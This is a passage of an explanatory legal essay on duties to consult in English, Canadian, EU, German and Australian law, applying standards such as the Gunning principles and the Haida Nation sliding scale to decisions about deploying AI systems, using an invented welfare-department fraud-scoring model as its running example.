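# Legal standards for meaningful consultation and their use in AI deployment decisions

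## What a duty to consult is and where it comes from

A duty to consult is a legal obligation to ask people for their views before taking a decision that affects them, and to weigh their answers. The decision stays with whoever had it before. A council that must consult parents about closing a school can still close it against their wishes, but the parents are entitled to a fair process and can go to court if they don't get one. In a judicial review, the court examines whether a public body made its decision lawfully, without remaking the decision. If the consultation was bad enough, the court may quash the decision, and the body must then decide again.

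The law can require consultation even when it may not change the decision. Legal Action Group's *R (Moseley) v Haringey LBC* reproduces three reasons for this that Lord Wilson gave in the UK Supreme Court in 2014, in a dispute over a London borough's cuts to council tax support. Fair consultation tends to produce better decisions, because the decision-maker receives the relevant information and tests it. It also spares people a sense of injustice and, where a measure applies to every inhabitant of an area, serves a democratic purpose. Lord Reed, in the same case, thought fairness mattered mostly for decisions about particular people's legally protected interests, and that the point of consulting on a tax scheme for everyone was public participation. AI systems fall into both categories, since a scheduling tool may govern the shifts of forty nurses while a chatbot on a tax office's website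 answers anyone with a question.

### The main sources

Legislators and judges built these duties separately, and the duties differ in who owes them and to whom.

In Canada, the duty to consult has constitutional force. It requires the Crown, meaning the federal or provincial state, to consult Indigenous peoples before acting in a way that might harm rights they hold or credibly claim. In *Haida Nation v. British Columbia (Minister of Forests)* (2004), the Supreme Court of Canada derived the duty from the honour of the Crown, the principle that the Crown must deal honourably with Indigenous peoples. Consultation must be meaningful and may require the Crown to change its plans, but the Crown has no duty to reach agreement.

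The Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (UNDRIP) sets a higher aim for consultation (United Nations, 2007). Under Article 19, states must consult Indigenous peoples, through those peoples' own representative institutions, "in order to obtain their free, prior and informed consent" (FPIC) before adopting laws or administrative measures that may affect them. Article 32 contains a similar rule for projects on their lands. The declaration is not a treaty, and its preamble describes it as "a standard of achievement", so how far it binds a particular government depends largely on what that government has done to implement it domestically.

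Environmental law extends consultation to the general public, usually through environmental impact assessments. An authority or developer studies a project's likely effects before approval and usually invites public comment. The US National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to consider environmental effects before they decide. However, the Council on Environmental Quality finalized the removal of its regulations under the Act in *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), and Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program reports in its *Environmental Justice Tracker* (2026) that several agencies' new procedures limit public comment and make publishing a draft impact statement optional. The main international text is the *Convention on Access to Information, Public Participation in Decision-Making* (1998), better known as the Aarhus Convention.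 It requires authorities deciding whether to permit a listed activity, such as a refinery or a large power station, to let the public take part early, "when all options are open", take due account of the result, and publish their reasons.

European employment law extends the duty to private firms. A works council is an elected body of employees that the employer must consult on certain decisions. The European Union's *Directive 2002/14/EC* (2002) sets minimum requirements, which each member state applies either to undertakings with at least 50 employees or to establishments with at least 20. It covers decisions likely to bring "substantial changes in work organisation". The employer must meet the employees' representatives about these decisions, give a reasoned response to their opinion, and consult with a view to reaching agreement.

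German law goes further and names AI. The Works Constitution Act requires the employer to inform the works council of plans for working procedures, "including the use of artificial intelligence" (in the Federal Ministry of Justice's English text), and to consult it early enough for its objections to shape the plans. When the council has to assess an AI system, the Act treats an outside expert as necessary. The council also has a right of co-determination over technical devices designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The employer needs its agreement, and a conciliation committee decides if the two sides cannot agree. Courts have already applied such rules to AI tools.

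English common law, the law that judges have built up case by case, imposes no general duty to consult. In *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Eveleigh and Others* (2023), the Court of Appeal listed three ways in which a public body can acquire one. A statute may impose it. People may have a legitimate expectation of it, because the body promised to consult or has consistently done so in the past. Or it may be conspicuously unfair not to consult. A body that consults voluntarily must still do so properly, but not every request for views is a consultation. In *Eveleigh*, a lower court had quashed the government's National Disability Strategy because a survey of disabled people fell short of the standards for a consultation. The Court of Appeal reversed that ruling because the survey did not have to meet those standards.

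### The Gunning principles

The standards for meaningful consultation began as a barrister's argument in a case about school closures. The London Borough of Brent proposed to close several schools and merge them with others (four schools in the Court of Appeal's account, two in the Supreme Court's). It sent parents a brief document that contained very little about costs. Most parents received it on 4 or 5 June and had to answer by 15 June. Brent's own education committee called the consultation wholly inadequate and recommended that Brent consider alternatives. On 12 July Brent adopted proposals that differed from those it had put to parents, and opponents went to court.

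Their counsel, Stephen Sedley, submitted that a consultation needs four things if it is to have any sensible content. These are now the Gunning principles, after the 1985 case, *R v Brent London Borough Council, ex parte Gunning*:

1. **Formative stage.** The body must consult while it can still change or drop the proposal.
2. **Enough information.** It must give sufficient reasons for the proposal to allow "intelligent consideration and response".
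3. **Enough time.** People must have adequate time to consider the proposal and reply.
4. **Conscientious consideration.** The body must take the responses conscientiously into account when it settles the decision.

Mr Justice Hodgson held that no statute obliged Brent to consult the parents, but that they had a legitimate expectation of being consulted. He found the consultation document misleading and the time allowed unreasonably short, and he thought the altered proposals called for a fresh consultation. He never expressly adopted Sedley's list. The Court of Appeal did so later in *Coughlan*, a case about the closure of a home for seriously ill patients, in which Sedley was one of the judges. The Supreme Court also endorsed the list in 2014, when Lord Wilson found it hard to see how anyone could reject or improve the four requirements.

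The principles contain no numbers, and how long a consultation must last has remained a question for each case. In July 1985 an MP asked whether the government had advised local education authorities on a minimum consultation period as a result of the judgment. Hansard (1985), the official record of debates, records that the minister said it had not, because existing guidance already called for adequate consultation in the twelve months before an authority published its proposals.

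### Informing, consulting, accommodating and seeking consent

The European Union's directive defines information as the transmission of data that lets employees' representatives examine a subject, and consultation as "the exchange of views and establishment of dialogue". Unlike information, consultation must therefore go both ways.

A council that writes to parents to announce a school closure informs them. It consults them if it writes while the closure is only a proposal, asks what they think and considers the replies. Accommodation means changing a plan, or attaching conditions to it, to meet concerns raised in consultation. For example, the council might keep the school open until the oldest pupils have sat their exams. Seeking consent means asking for the parents' agreement. If the law requires that agreement, the school stays open until they give it. German co-determination comes close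 to a consent rule, except that a committee can break a deadlock.

Consultation can also be a sham. Box-ticking consultation means asking for views in due form when the answers cannot affect the decision.

Scholars had that worry well before the English courts had the Gunning principles. Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation* (1969) drew on US federal programmes for poor neighbourhoods, having advised the government on citizen participation in them. She argued that participation without a redistribution of power is an empty ritual, and she ranked its forms by how much power they give citizens.

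| Rung | Name | What happens | Arnstein's group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Citizen control | Citizens run the programme | Citizen power |
| 7 | Delegated power | Citizens hold most of the seats where decisions happen | Citizen power |
| 6 | Partnership | Citizens negotiate and trade with officials | Citizen power |
| 5 | Placation | Citizens advise, officials keep the right to decide | Tokenism |
| 4 | Consultation | Officials ask for opinions and guarantee nothing | Tokenism |
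| 3 | Informing | Officials tell people about the plan | Tokenism |
| 2 | Therapy | Officials set out to "cure" the citizens | Nonparticipation |
| 1 | Manipulation | Officials use committees to engineer support | Nonparticipation |

Consultation is only halfway up Arnstein's ladder. On its own, she wrote, it is a "window-dressing ritual" that gives officials evidence of having gone through the motions. In one of her examples, poor mothers who were surveyed put playgrounds for small children at the top of their wish lists. Most had answered without knowing their options, and she suspected they would have answered differently had they known that free health insurance was possible. In New Haven, Connecticut, officials told 300 mostly hostile residents that attending the meeting was itself participation in planning, and called for a vote on each part of a funding proposal that residents had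 not helped draft.

These anecdotes show how consultation can go wrong, but not how often it does. Arnstein conceded that real programmes might have 150 rungs, that neither officials nor the poor are a single bloc, and that consulting people can be a legitimate step towards fuller participation. The Gunning principles address part of her complaint. A survey that hides the options would struggle to meet the second principle, and the fourth requires attention to replies, which is missing from her fourth rung.

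A duty to consult does not transfer the power to decide. In July 2026 the Court of Appeal quashed a London council's decision to close an adult education centre because the council had not consulted the 99 learners with learning difficulties and disabilities who used it, or their carers. Local Government Lawyer's *Lack of consultation sees Court of Appeal quash decision by council* (2026) quotes a solicitor for the claimant, who said the ruling confirmed that the students "had a right to be heard all along". Yet according to the Solicitors Journal's *R (BUJ) v London Borough of Bromley* (2026), the court thought it possible, perhaps probable, that the council would make the same decision again. On Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, the learners would presumably be on rung four (consultation), or rung five (placation) at best.

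### Decisions to deploy AI

A deployment decision is a decision to buy, pilot, roll out, extend or substantially update an AI system, or to approve the infrastructure it runs on. Public agencies make these decisions when they buy software to sort applications, employers when they install tools that rate staff, and private developers when they release a model or build a data centre.

In most places no general law obliges organisations to consult the people affected by their decisions about AI. A duty exists only if the decision falls under an older source, such as employment, public or environmental law. A German employer will often have to consult. An English public body may have to if it has promised to or if the fairness argument is strong enough. A data centre may fall under environmental law because of its power supply, since the Aarhus Convention's list of activities includes combustion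 installations with a heat input of 50 megawatts or more. A company that releases a chatbot to the public seems to fall outside all of these sources.

The EU's AI Act does not fill the gap. Under Article 27, some organisations that use high-risk AI must first assess its impact on fundamental rights. This is a form of algorithmic impact assessment, a study of an automated or AI system's likely effects on people. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) traces how negotiations narrowed the duty. The European Parliament wanted it to cover nearly all high-risk systems, and wanted organisations to involve representatives of the people likely to be affected, as far as possible, and give them six weeks to respond. The final text dropped the requirement to involve representatives; a recital, which explains the law but is not binding, mentions only that organisations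 "could involve" them. The duty to assess now applies only to public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. It also does not cover every cloud contract, data-centre investment or model partnership, as *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out.

Elsewhere, the Act imposes a duty to inform. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) lists notice to workers and their representatives before a system is introduced in the workplace, and notice to people subject to its use. The law firm Covington, in *Works council rights in AI implementation projects* (2026), also reads Article 26(7) as requiring employers to inform the works council before using a high-risk system. Any right to be consulted must come from other law, which the Act leaves in place,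 as another firm, Freshfields, notes.

### An invented example: the welfare department

Suppose a government welfare department pays benefits to about 200,000 households. It plans to buy a model that gives each claim a risk score and flags the highest-scoring ones for a fraud check. The vendor trained the model on records of the department's past fraud investigations. A flag sends the claim to an investigator rather than refusing it. The investigator may ask for documents and hold back payment until the check is over.

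The department has picked the vendor but has not signed the contract. It plans to run a six-month pilot in one region and, if managers like the results, extend the model nationwide. The claimants include disabled people, recent migrants and members of Indigenous communities, and about 900 caseworkers would have to work with the flags. The department has not yet told the claimants or the caseworkers about the plan.

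## When a duty to consult arises and how much it demands

Before the welfare department signs its contract, its lawyers would need to know whether the law requires it to consult anyone and, if so, how thoroughly. Canadian courts have probably developed the fullest answers. They use a test for when the duty arises and a sliding scale for how much it demands, both from *Haida Nation*, a case about logging.

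### Logging on claimed land

The Haida people have claimed title to Haida Gwaii, a group of islands off British Columbia, for more than a century. In 1961 the province gave a forestry firm a tree farm licence, an exclusive long-term right to harvest timber, over almost a quarter of the islands' land. The minister replaced the licence in 1981, 1995 and 2000, and in 1999 approved its transfer to another firm, Weyerhaeuser. The Haida had objected since at least 1994. The minister refused to consult them about the last two replacements, saying no law required it.

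The Haida had not yet proved their title in court, which would take many years. The old-growth cedar they traditionally used for canoes and totem poles takes generations to grow back, and they feared the forest would be gone by the time they won the land. The province answered that until they proved their claim, it owed them only the ordinary fairness that officials owe anyone whose interests a decision affects. It also thought a duty to consult about unproven claims would be unworkable, because nobody could tell how much consultation a contested claim required.

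The Supreme Court of Canada rejected both arguments. It held that the Crown, acting honourably, could keep managing the forest but could not disregard interests the Haida were seriously pursuing.

### The trigger

The duty arises when the Crown knows, or ought to know, that an Aboriginal right or title may exist, and is considering a step that might harm it. A ministry therefore cannot avoid the duty by failing to check for claims. The claim need only be credible. Chief Justice McLachlin acknowledged that it is hard to discuss a right whose limits are unsettled, but she addressed this by varying what the duty requires with the strength of the claim, so a doubtful claim may require only notice.

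The province also argued that it had consulted the Haida later, before issuing the cutting permits that authorised felling. The Court thought this was too late. The licence holder's inventories and timber analysis helped determine the annual limit on cutting, which shaped the permits. By the permit stage, the Haida could have little effect on how much timber the company took.

*Rio Tinto Alcan Inc. v. Carrier Sekani Tribal Council* (2010) requires claimants to show that a new Crown decision could cause a new harm to the right they claim. In the 1950s British Columbia allowed the aluminium company Alcan to dam the Nechako River for power without consulting the First Nations who claim rights there. In 2007 Alcan agreed to sell surplus electricity to BC Hydro, a public utility, and the First Nations sought consultation about the sale. The Supreme Court accepted that BC Hydro acted for the Crown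 and that signing the contract was Crown conduct. However, it held that no duty arose because the provincial utilities commission had found that the sale would not change the river's water levels or management. Speculative harms are not enough, and neither are past wrongs, for which the claimant may have to seek damages instead.

The limit matters for AI systems that are already running. Suppose the welfare department bought its model five years ago without consulting anyone. Under the reasoning in *Rio Tinto*, moving the model to a new hosting provider would not trigger a duty if the scores stayed the same. Retraining it on new records might, because the retrained model could flag different people. Renewing the contract without changing the model is a harder case. Replacing the Haida licence triggered the duty because it allowed more logging of a limited stock of cedar, and claimants could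 argue that renewing the contract likewise exposes more people to withheld payments. The department would answer that the model had not changed, just as the river had not changed in *Rio Tinto*.

In *Mikisew Cree First Nation v. Canada* (2018), most of the Supreme Court's judges held that ministers owe no duty to consult while they develop a bill. A government could therefore avoid the duty while writing its AI system into a statute, though probably not when officials later used their powers under that statute.

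### The scale

Once the duty exists, the depth of consultation required depends on the apparent strength of the claim and the seriousness of the possible harm. If the claim is weak, the right limited or the likely harm minor, the Crown may only have to give notice, disclose information and discuss any issues the notice raises. If the claim is strong, the right matters greatly to the people who hold it and money could not compensate for the damage, the law may require deep consultation. That can include a chance to make submissions, a formal role in making the decision, and written reasons showing how the people's concerns affected the outcome. Most cases fall between these extremes.

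The duty owed to the Haida was near the top of the range. The trial judge had found a "reasonable probability" that they could prove title to at least some of the islands' coastal and inland areas, and a "substantial probability" that they could prove a right to harvest old red cedar, which was in limited supply, in the licence area. The province therefore owed them something significantly deeper than mere consultation, but it had not consulted them at all about replacing the licence.

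The level of consultation required also "may change as the process goes on and new information comes to light". A department piloting an AI model might reasonably start with modest consultation if it expects the model to be accurate. If the pilot then showed that the model flagged disabled claimants twice as often as others with similar records, the possible harm would be more serious, and the department would owe deeper consultation before using the model nationwide.

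The government makes the first assessment, which is a weakness because it has an interest in finding the claim weak and the harm slight. The Court therefore allowed judges to correct the assessment. If the government misjudges the seriousness of the claim or of the harm, a court will probably treat that as a legal error and substitute the right answer. If the government gets both right, the court asks only whether its process was reasonable.

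### Why companies do not owe the duty

The Supreme Court held that Weyerhaeuser had no duty to consult the Haida, reversing British Columbia's Court of Appeal, which had held that both the company and the province did. The duty comes from the Crown's assumption of sovereignty over land and resources that Indigenous peoples had formerly held, and a timber company had assumed no sovereignty. One appeal judge had wanted to bind the company so that the Haida would have an effective remedy. Chief Justice McLachlin replied that the need for a remedy could not make the company liable. She also thought the province had enough power over the company to provide a remedy itself. It could vary Weyerhaeuser's permits or amend its management plan, and it had recently passed a law taking back 20 per cent of licence holders' harvesting rights.

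The Crown may delegate the practical work of consultation. Companies seeking approval for a project often run meetings and collect responses, and the Haida Gwaii licence required Weyerhaeuser to identify and consult Aboriginal people who claimed an interest in the area. The Crown remains legally responsible for consultation, though a company can be liable to Indigenous peoples for its own negligence, breach of contract or dishonesty.

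If these rules applied to the welfare department, its vendor could organise sessions with claimants, but the department would be responsible for any failings in them. The department would also need a contract that let it change the model or stop using it, much as the province could vary the timber permits. A private firm that releases a chatbot owes no such duty, however much the chatbot affects Indigenous peoples. When a company needs a public permit, the government's decision on that permit can trigger the duty, as in the dispute over the proposed Wonder Valley data centre in Alberta.

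### Mineral claims granted by a website

The Canadian case closest to automated decision-making is a dispute about mining. Wright (2023) called the duty to consult "a relatively mature area of law" in *British Columbia Free Entry Mining System Triggers Duty to Consult*. British Columbia's mining rules were much older, dating back to 1859. Anyone with a "free miner" certificate could register a claim over unclaimed Crown land, and the province had moved registration to a website that granted claims automatically. A claim gave its holder the right to explore the area and dig for minerals, though commercial mining needed further approval. The province consulted First Nations only when a holder applied for the later permits.

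The Gitxaała Nation, which claims territory around Banks Island on the north coast, and the Ehattesaht First Nation, which claims territory on the west coast of Vancouver Island, took British Columbia to court. Neither has a treaty. They argued that the province breached its duty to consult by granting interests in their territories through a registry that had no step for consulting them. The province replied that registering a mineral claim did too little harm to trigger the duty.

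In *Gitxaala v. British Columbia (Chief Gold Commissioner)* (2023), Justice Ross of the Supreme Court of British Columbia ruled for the First Nations on this point. He found that the online system for registering mineral claims harmed places of cultural and spiritual importance to them and their rights to own and profit from the minerals. The mining statute itself was constitutional because it already gave the Chief Gold Commissioner, the official in charge of mineral claims, enough discretion to build in consultation. Ross declared that the province owed a duty to consult, and suspended the declaration for 18 months so that officials could design a new process. He refused to cancel the challenged claims or to stop new registrations in the meantime. Lawson Lundell's *Recording Mineral Claims Triggers a Duty to Consult* points out that the ruling still affected the online system throughout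 the province. In March 2025, as the suspension ended, the province began consulting First Nations before registering new claims.

The litigation then turned to British Columbia's 2019 Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples Act (DRIPA), which commits the province to bringing its laws into line with UNDRIP. Ross held that DRIPA did not make UNDRIP part of provincial law and gave the First Nations nothing that a court could enforce. The Gitxaała Nation appealed his refusal to cancel the claims, stop further automatic registration and apply UNDRIP, but did not appeal his declaration on the duty to consult.

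On 5 December 2025 the province's Court of Appeal allowed the appeals two to one. According to Fasken's *UNDRIP in Action* (2025), the majority declared the mineral claims regime inconsistent with Article 32(2) of UNDRIP, on consultation about projects that affect Indigenous lands. JFK Law's *BC Court of Appeal Confirms Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples* reads the judgment as making UNDRIP part of the province's law with immediate effect. The majority also found that DRIPA obliges the government to consult and cooperate with Indigenous peoples in removing inconsistencies between UNDRIP and provincial law. That obligation is broader than the one in *Haida Nation* because it covers the content of the laws. McCarthy Tétrault's *B.C. Court of Appeal finds mineral tenure regime inconsistent with UNDRIP* warned that the ruling created new uncertainty about how much consultation a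 project needs.

The Supreme Court of Canada agreed in May 2026 to hear the province's appeal. CFJC Today's *Supreme Court of Canada to hear appeal* (2026) reported that the government welcomed the news but might still amend DRIPA. Bennett Jones, in *Supreme Court to Hear Landmark Case Involving Mineral Rights and Licensing Regimes* (2026), expected the appeal to test whether the claim-staking model was viable. The Court's case file lists the attorneys general of Canada, four other provinces and the Northwest Territories, and dozens of First Nations, industry bodies and rights groups.

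The hearing may now be delayed or cancelled. A new Conservative government took office in November 2026 and plans to repeal DRIPA. On 2 December its attorney general, Caroline Elliott, said she had asked the Court to postpone the hearing until after the legislature's spring 2027 session (Joveski, *B.C. seeks pause in Supreme Court case*, 2026). Elliott argued that repeal would make "all or virtually all aspects of the appeal moot", but accepted that it would not change the province's constitutional obligations (Fraser Valley News Network, *BC Attorney General Asks Supreme Court of Canada to Hold Off*, 2026). Repeal should not affect Ross's finding on the duty to consult, which rests on the constitution, but it would remove the basis for the broader duty to bring the province's laws into line with UNDRIP.

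### What the registry case decides about automation

Ross found that the duty was triggered by "the current system of issuance of mineral claims". No official decided whether to grant each claim, so there was no point at which someone could have consulted about an individual claim. The duty attached to running the system, and the official who ran it was responsible for fixing it. Automating a decision does not remove a government's duty to consult about the results.

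The Yukon Court of Appeal reached a similar result in 2012, in *Ross River Dena Council v. Government of Yukon*. A human official recorded the mining claims in that case, but his role was much like a website's because the statute gave him no discretion to refuse a claim that met the formal requirements. The court held that the government could not rely on this lack of discretion to justify not consulting, and that a regime with no room for consultation was defective.

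The British Columbia ruling is nevertheless narrower than it may look. The province conceded that it knew of the First Nations' claims and that it was contemplating conduct within the meaning of *Haida Nation*. The dispute was therefore mostly about harm, and Ross did not have to decide whether an automated output is a government's own "conduct". The parties also agreed that he should not decide how deep the consultation had to be. The registry used fixed rules rather than AI, and officials could have described those rules to the First Nations in a few pages. Officials may not know whom an AI risk model will burden until they test it, which makes early consultation harder and gives people less to respond to.

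The welfare model also differs because an investigator looks at each flagged claim. The department might say that claimants can put their case to the investigator, just as the province said that First Nations could put theirs at the permit stage. That would help a claimant who could explain an odd bank transfer, but it would not let anyone question the vendor's use of old fraud investigations as training data or the score at which the model raises a flag. Those choices are closer to the annual limit on logging in *Haida Nation*, which the Haida could no longer influence by the time they saw a permit.

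### The English threshold

In Canada, the duty depends on what the government knows and what effects its plans might have. In England, unless a statute requires consultation, the duty depends largely on what the public body has promised or chosen to do, and courts have been careful about which exercises they treat as consultation.

The online survey in *Eveleigh* used mostly multiple-choice questions and did not set out what the government's disability strategy might contain. The Court of Appeal held that the Gunning principles apply when a public body puts forward a proposal for comment. They are poorly suited to a survey that gathers information before any proposal exists, because the public body has nothing yet to give reasons for.

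The same court reasoned similarly in May 2025, in a challenge by the campaign group Liberty to regulations on protest. The Home Secretary had lowered the threshold at which the police could restrict a demonstration by defining "serious disruption" to include anything more than minor. Officials had discussed the plan with the police but not with protest groups. A lower court called this a one-sided and therefore unfair consultation. The Court of Appeal held that the talks with the police were not a consultation subject to those standards of fairness. The government still lost, because Parliament had not given the minister power to redefine the term that way.

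This caution is sensible because officials would ask fewer questions if every request for views brought the full Gunning requirements with it, and they often need to talk to the people who will operate a policy before they can draft one. But it also lets a public body learn what it wants from the groups it finds useful and owe nothing to the rest. AI projects are particularly open to this because agencies routinely hold workshops with vendors and test prototypes on staff. Under the English cases, an online survey asking claimants how they feel about AI would probably not count as a consultation. If the department published its plan to score claims and invited comments, it would have to meet the Gunning requirements. A department that wanted to avoid litigation would therefore have a reason to prefer the survey.

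### Two AI systems on the Canadian scale

Legally, most AI deployments would not trigger the duty to consult, so the Haida scale would not apply. The department would not owe the duty just because some of its claimants are Indigenous, because the duty protects Aboriginal and treaty rights, which do not usually include social security. There could be exceptions. In Treaty 6, signed on the prairies in 1876, the Crown promised help in times of famine or pestilence, and a First Nation might argue that this promise extends to income support today. The claim would only have to be credible to trigger the duty. A nation might also argue that training a model on its members' records interferes with its right to govern its own affairs. That argument looks harder to make, because Ross's judgment examined harm to the First Nations' own legal orders but did not include it among the harms that triggered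 the duty.

However, the scale is also useful for judging how much consultation is proportionate in many cases where it doesn't legally apply. Suppose the department also wants to give its 900 caseworkers an office chatbot that drafts letters, which they check before sending. Nobody's entitlement depends on the chatbot, and a bad draft is easy to correct, so it belongs at the low end of the scale. The department should tell staff about the chatbot, explain what it does with their data and answer any questions.

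The fraud model calls for much deeper consultation because it could interrupt benefits to people who are legally entitled to them. Back payment would eventually replace the money but would not undo an eviction or weeks without enough food, and *Haida Nation* treats harm that money cannot repair as a reason for deep consultation. Small changes to either system would change how much consultation it requires.

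| Deployment decision | What people could lose | Consultation by analogy with *Haida Nation* |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot drafts letters that caseworkers check | Little that a correction would not fix | Notice, information and answers to questions |
| Managers use the chatbot's logs to rate caseworkers | Privacy at work, pay and promotion | Meetings with staff representatives and a reasoned reply |
| Fraud model flags claims, but payments continue during checks | Time and privacy; some may give up their claims | Submissions from claimants' groups and a published response |
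| Fraud model flags claims and investigators may hold back payment | Rent and food money | Submissions, a formal part in the decision and written reasons |

The table also shows that the department could reduce its burden by promising to keep paying people until an investigator finds a problem. This would remove the worst of the harm, and with it much of the case for deep consultation.

### Whether the scale can work without constitutional rights

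The obvious objection to applying the scale to AI deployment is that the reason for the scale is missing there. The Haida had a claim to land that they occupied before the Crown arrived, and section 35 of Canada's constitution protects such rights. Consultation protected the land while the parties negotiated or litigated the claim. Welfare claimants and office workers have no unresolved claim of this kind against the state. Without one, the scale loses one of its two measures, the strength of the claim, and an agency would assess only how much harm a system might do, which ordinary risk assessments already cover.

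One reply is to replace the strength of the claim with the strength of some other legal entitlement. Benefit rights are the easiest case. A person who meets the statutory conditions is owed the money now, which is a firmer position than the Haida had in 2004. Equality law could serve the same purpose where a model may treat disabled people or migrants worse than others. Privacy law could too. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations carrying out a data protection impact assessment to seek the views of the people concerned, or their representatives, "where appropriate". That phrase leaves organisations a lot of discretion, and a scale based on the strength of the right and the seriousness of the harm would help them decide when consultation is appropriate.

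The objector can answer that these rights come with their own remedies, since a claimant who loses a payment can appeal and a worker can bring a discrimination case. But an appeal comes after the loss, and it may restore one person's payment without changing the threshold that caused the flag. The Supreme Court of Canada had a similar concern when it refused to leave the Haida to prove their title first and seek a remedy afterwards.

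Courts have imposed related but more limited duties outside the Indigenous rights cases. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the English Court of Appeal held that a police force had breached its equality duty because it had not taken reasonable steps to check whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The force could have met that duty to investigate without consulting the public. Canadian administrative law also has a sliding scale that does not depend on the constitution. Under *Baker v. Canada* (1999), the procedure that officials owe a person increases with, among other things, the importance of the decision to that person. Because *Baker* concerns decisions about individuals, it would do little for a claimant who wanted a say in whether the department bought the model, though it would help one whose payment an investigator had stopped.

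So the reply is stronger as advice to legislators and agencies than as an argument in court. Judges would struggle to derive a requirement of deep consultation from a benefits statute that sets out its own procedures and does not mention it, but a legislature or cabinet could adopt the scale directly. Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* already grades automated systems into four levels by their likely impact and requires more peer review and human involvement at higher levels. The government could require more consultation at higher levels too.

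Even then, one feature of the Canadian duty would be difficult to copy. Aboriginal rights belong to a people collectively, and a First Nation usually has leaders or a governing body that the Crown can deal with. Benefit, equality and privacy rights mostly belong to individuals, so nobody has authority to speak for 200,000 households.

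## Whose views must be sought

Anyone consulting 200,000 households must first decide whom to approach. Courts in Australia and South Africa have dealt with similar problems in disputes over offshore oil and gas. In both countries, people on the coast valued the sea for reasons the companies had largely left out of their consultation.

### The Tiwi Islands and the "relevant person"

Santos, an Australian energy company, planned to drill up to eight gas wells in the Timor Sea, 138 km north of the Tiwi Islands. Before drilling, it needed the offshore regulator, NOPSEMA, to accept its environment plan. The regulations required it to consult each "relevant person" while preparing the plan. The term covered certain government departments, anyone else the company considered relevant, and any "person or organisation whose functions, interests or activities may be affected".

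Santos emailed an information package to the Tiwi Land Council, which represents the islands' Indigenous residents, but did not consult any of the eight clans who are the islands' traditional owners. Dennis Tipakalippa, an elder of the Munupi clan, whose land is closest to the drilling area, challenged NOPSEMA's acceptance of the plan and won. Santos appealed, and in December 2022 three judges of the Federal Court of Australia ruled against it in *Santos NA Barossa Pty Ltd v Tipakalippa* (2022).

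The clans had no recognised title to the water, because their statutory land rights stopped at the high-water mark and nobody had lodged a native title claim over that part of the sea. Santos argued that "interests" meant legal interests, which would have required it to consult the holder of a fishing licence but not a clan with a spiritual connection to the same water.

Justices Kenny and Mortimer gave "interests" the broad meaning it has in Australian law on fair procedure, where an interest need not be a legal right or have financial value. The regulations defined the environment to include communities and their culture, and consultation was meant to reveal harms the company might otherwise miss. A company that consulted only licence holders would miss some of them. Santos also couldn't plausibly claim to be unaware of the clans' connection, since in its own plan it had described Tiwi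 Islanders' ties to the sea and warned that an oil spill could disrupt traditional fishing.

Justice Lee, who agreed with the result, said a company must consult people if it can readily recognise that they have an interest "over and above a member of the public at large". That interest must exist before the project and independently of it. Everyone else has to rely on a separate public comment procedure, which Justice Lee thought few people would notice because the proposal appeared only on the regulator's website.

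### The argument that the class was too wide

Santos and NOPSEMA objected that this reading made the duty unworkable. The regulations required consultation with "each" relevant person, without a qualifier such as "reasonable efforts". They argued that if a cultural connection to the sea was enough, a company might have to find every individual who had one. Santos called the task "complex, difficult and indeterminate".

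The judges accepted that a company must be able to work out who the relevant persons are, but they used a comparison with native title to reject the argument that it must speak to each of them separately. Australia's Native Title Act says that "all the persons" in a claim group must authorise a claim, but courts have never required everyone to take part. They ask whether members had a reasonable opportunity to do so, for example through a clear notice of a meeting. In one case about whether imprisoned members had been able to participate, the court expected the organisers to have looked into every feasible way of including them, and accepted that they had made reasonable efforts.

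The same approach would work at sea. Properly notified meetings might well be enough to consult a clan that holds its interests in common, but an emailed package might not be, and a token exercise would certainly fail. Santos eventually consulted the clans, and NOPSEMA accepted a revised drilling plan in December 2023. The duty delayed the project by more than a year, but Santos was able to comply with it.

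The ruling leaves companies with a difficulty because the duty is strict. A company that overlooks a group by honest mistake has still failed to consult it, and may not find out until a court sets its approval aside.

### Attempts to rewrite the Australian rule

The government replaced the regulations in 2023 but kept them "in substantially the same form", according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Offshore Petroleum and Greenhouse Gas Storage (Environment) Regulations 2023* (2023). The department later acknowledged in *Clarifying consultation requirements for offshore petroleum and greenhouse gas storage regulatory approvals* that stakeholders still found the rules uncertain.

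In 2024 the government proposed a law that would have let the resources minister, Madeleine King, "clarify" whom companies had to consult. The Nightly's *Offshore gas* reported that the government shelved the plan after opposition from the Greens, Indigenous groups and environmentalists. Argus Media reported that King renewed the promise in May 2025.

A wider reform of environmental law, passed at the end of 2025, may have given the resources minister another way to change the consultation rules. Howey (2026) explains in *The special fossil fuel industry carve out* that the reform includes a power for the environment minister to declare that offshore activities approved by NOPSEMA need no separate environmental approval. With such a declaration in place, the resources minister could change the rules more easily. Howey runs an environmental campaign group and opposes the change. The power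 was not yet in force when she wrote in February 2026, but according to Allens' *Federal environmental reform* (2026), the last parts of the reform were due to start by 1 December. The environment department, DCCEEW, has since invited comments on draft regulations that include a NOPSEMA declaration.

Meanwhile, both sides have been working with the old wording. In early 2026 the industry's lobby group, Australian Energy Producers, was still asking the government to clarify it (*Pre-Budget submission 2026-27*, 2026). EDO, the legal centre that represented Tipakalippa, advises people whom a company has missed to write to the company and to NOPSEMA and assert that they are relevant persons (*Exploration Permits*, 2026).

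Allens reports that the environment minister made a national standard on community engagement in August 2026 and is developing another on engagement with First Nations.

### The Wild Coast

The Wild Coast is a 250-kilometre stretch of South Africa's Eastern Cape, where communities fish under customary rights and regard the sea as sacred. In 2013 the company Impact Africa applied to explore for oil and gas there. The government granted the right in 2014 and renewed it in 2017 and 2021, and Shell acquired a half share. In October 2021 Shell announced a seismic survey, which uses sound waves to map the rock beneath the seabed. Communities, fishers and campaign groups went to court, and in December the High Court stopped the survey while it considered the case.

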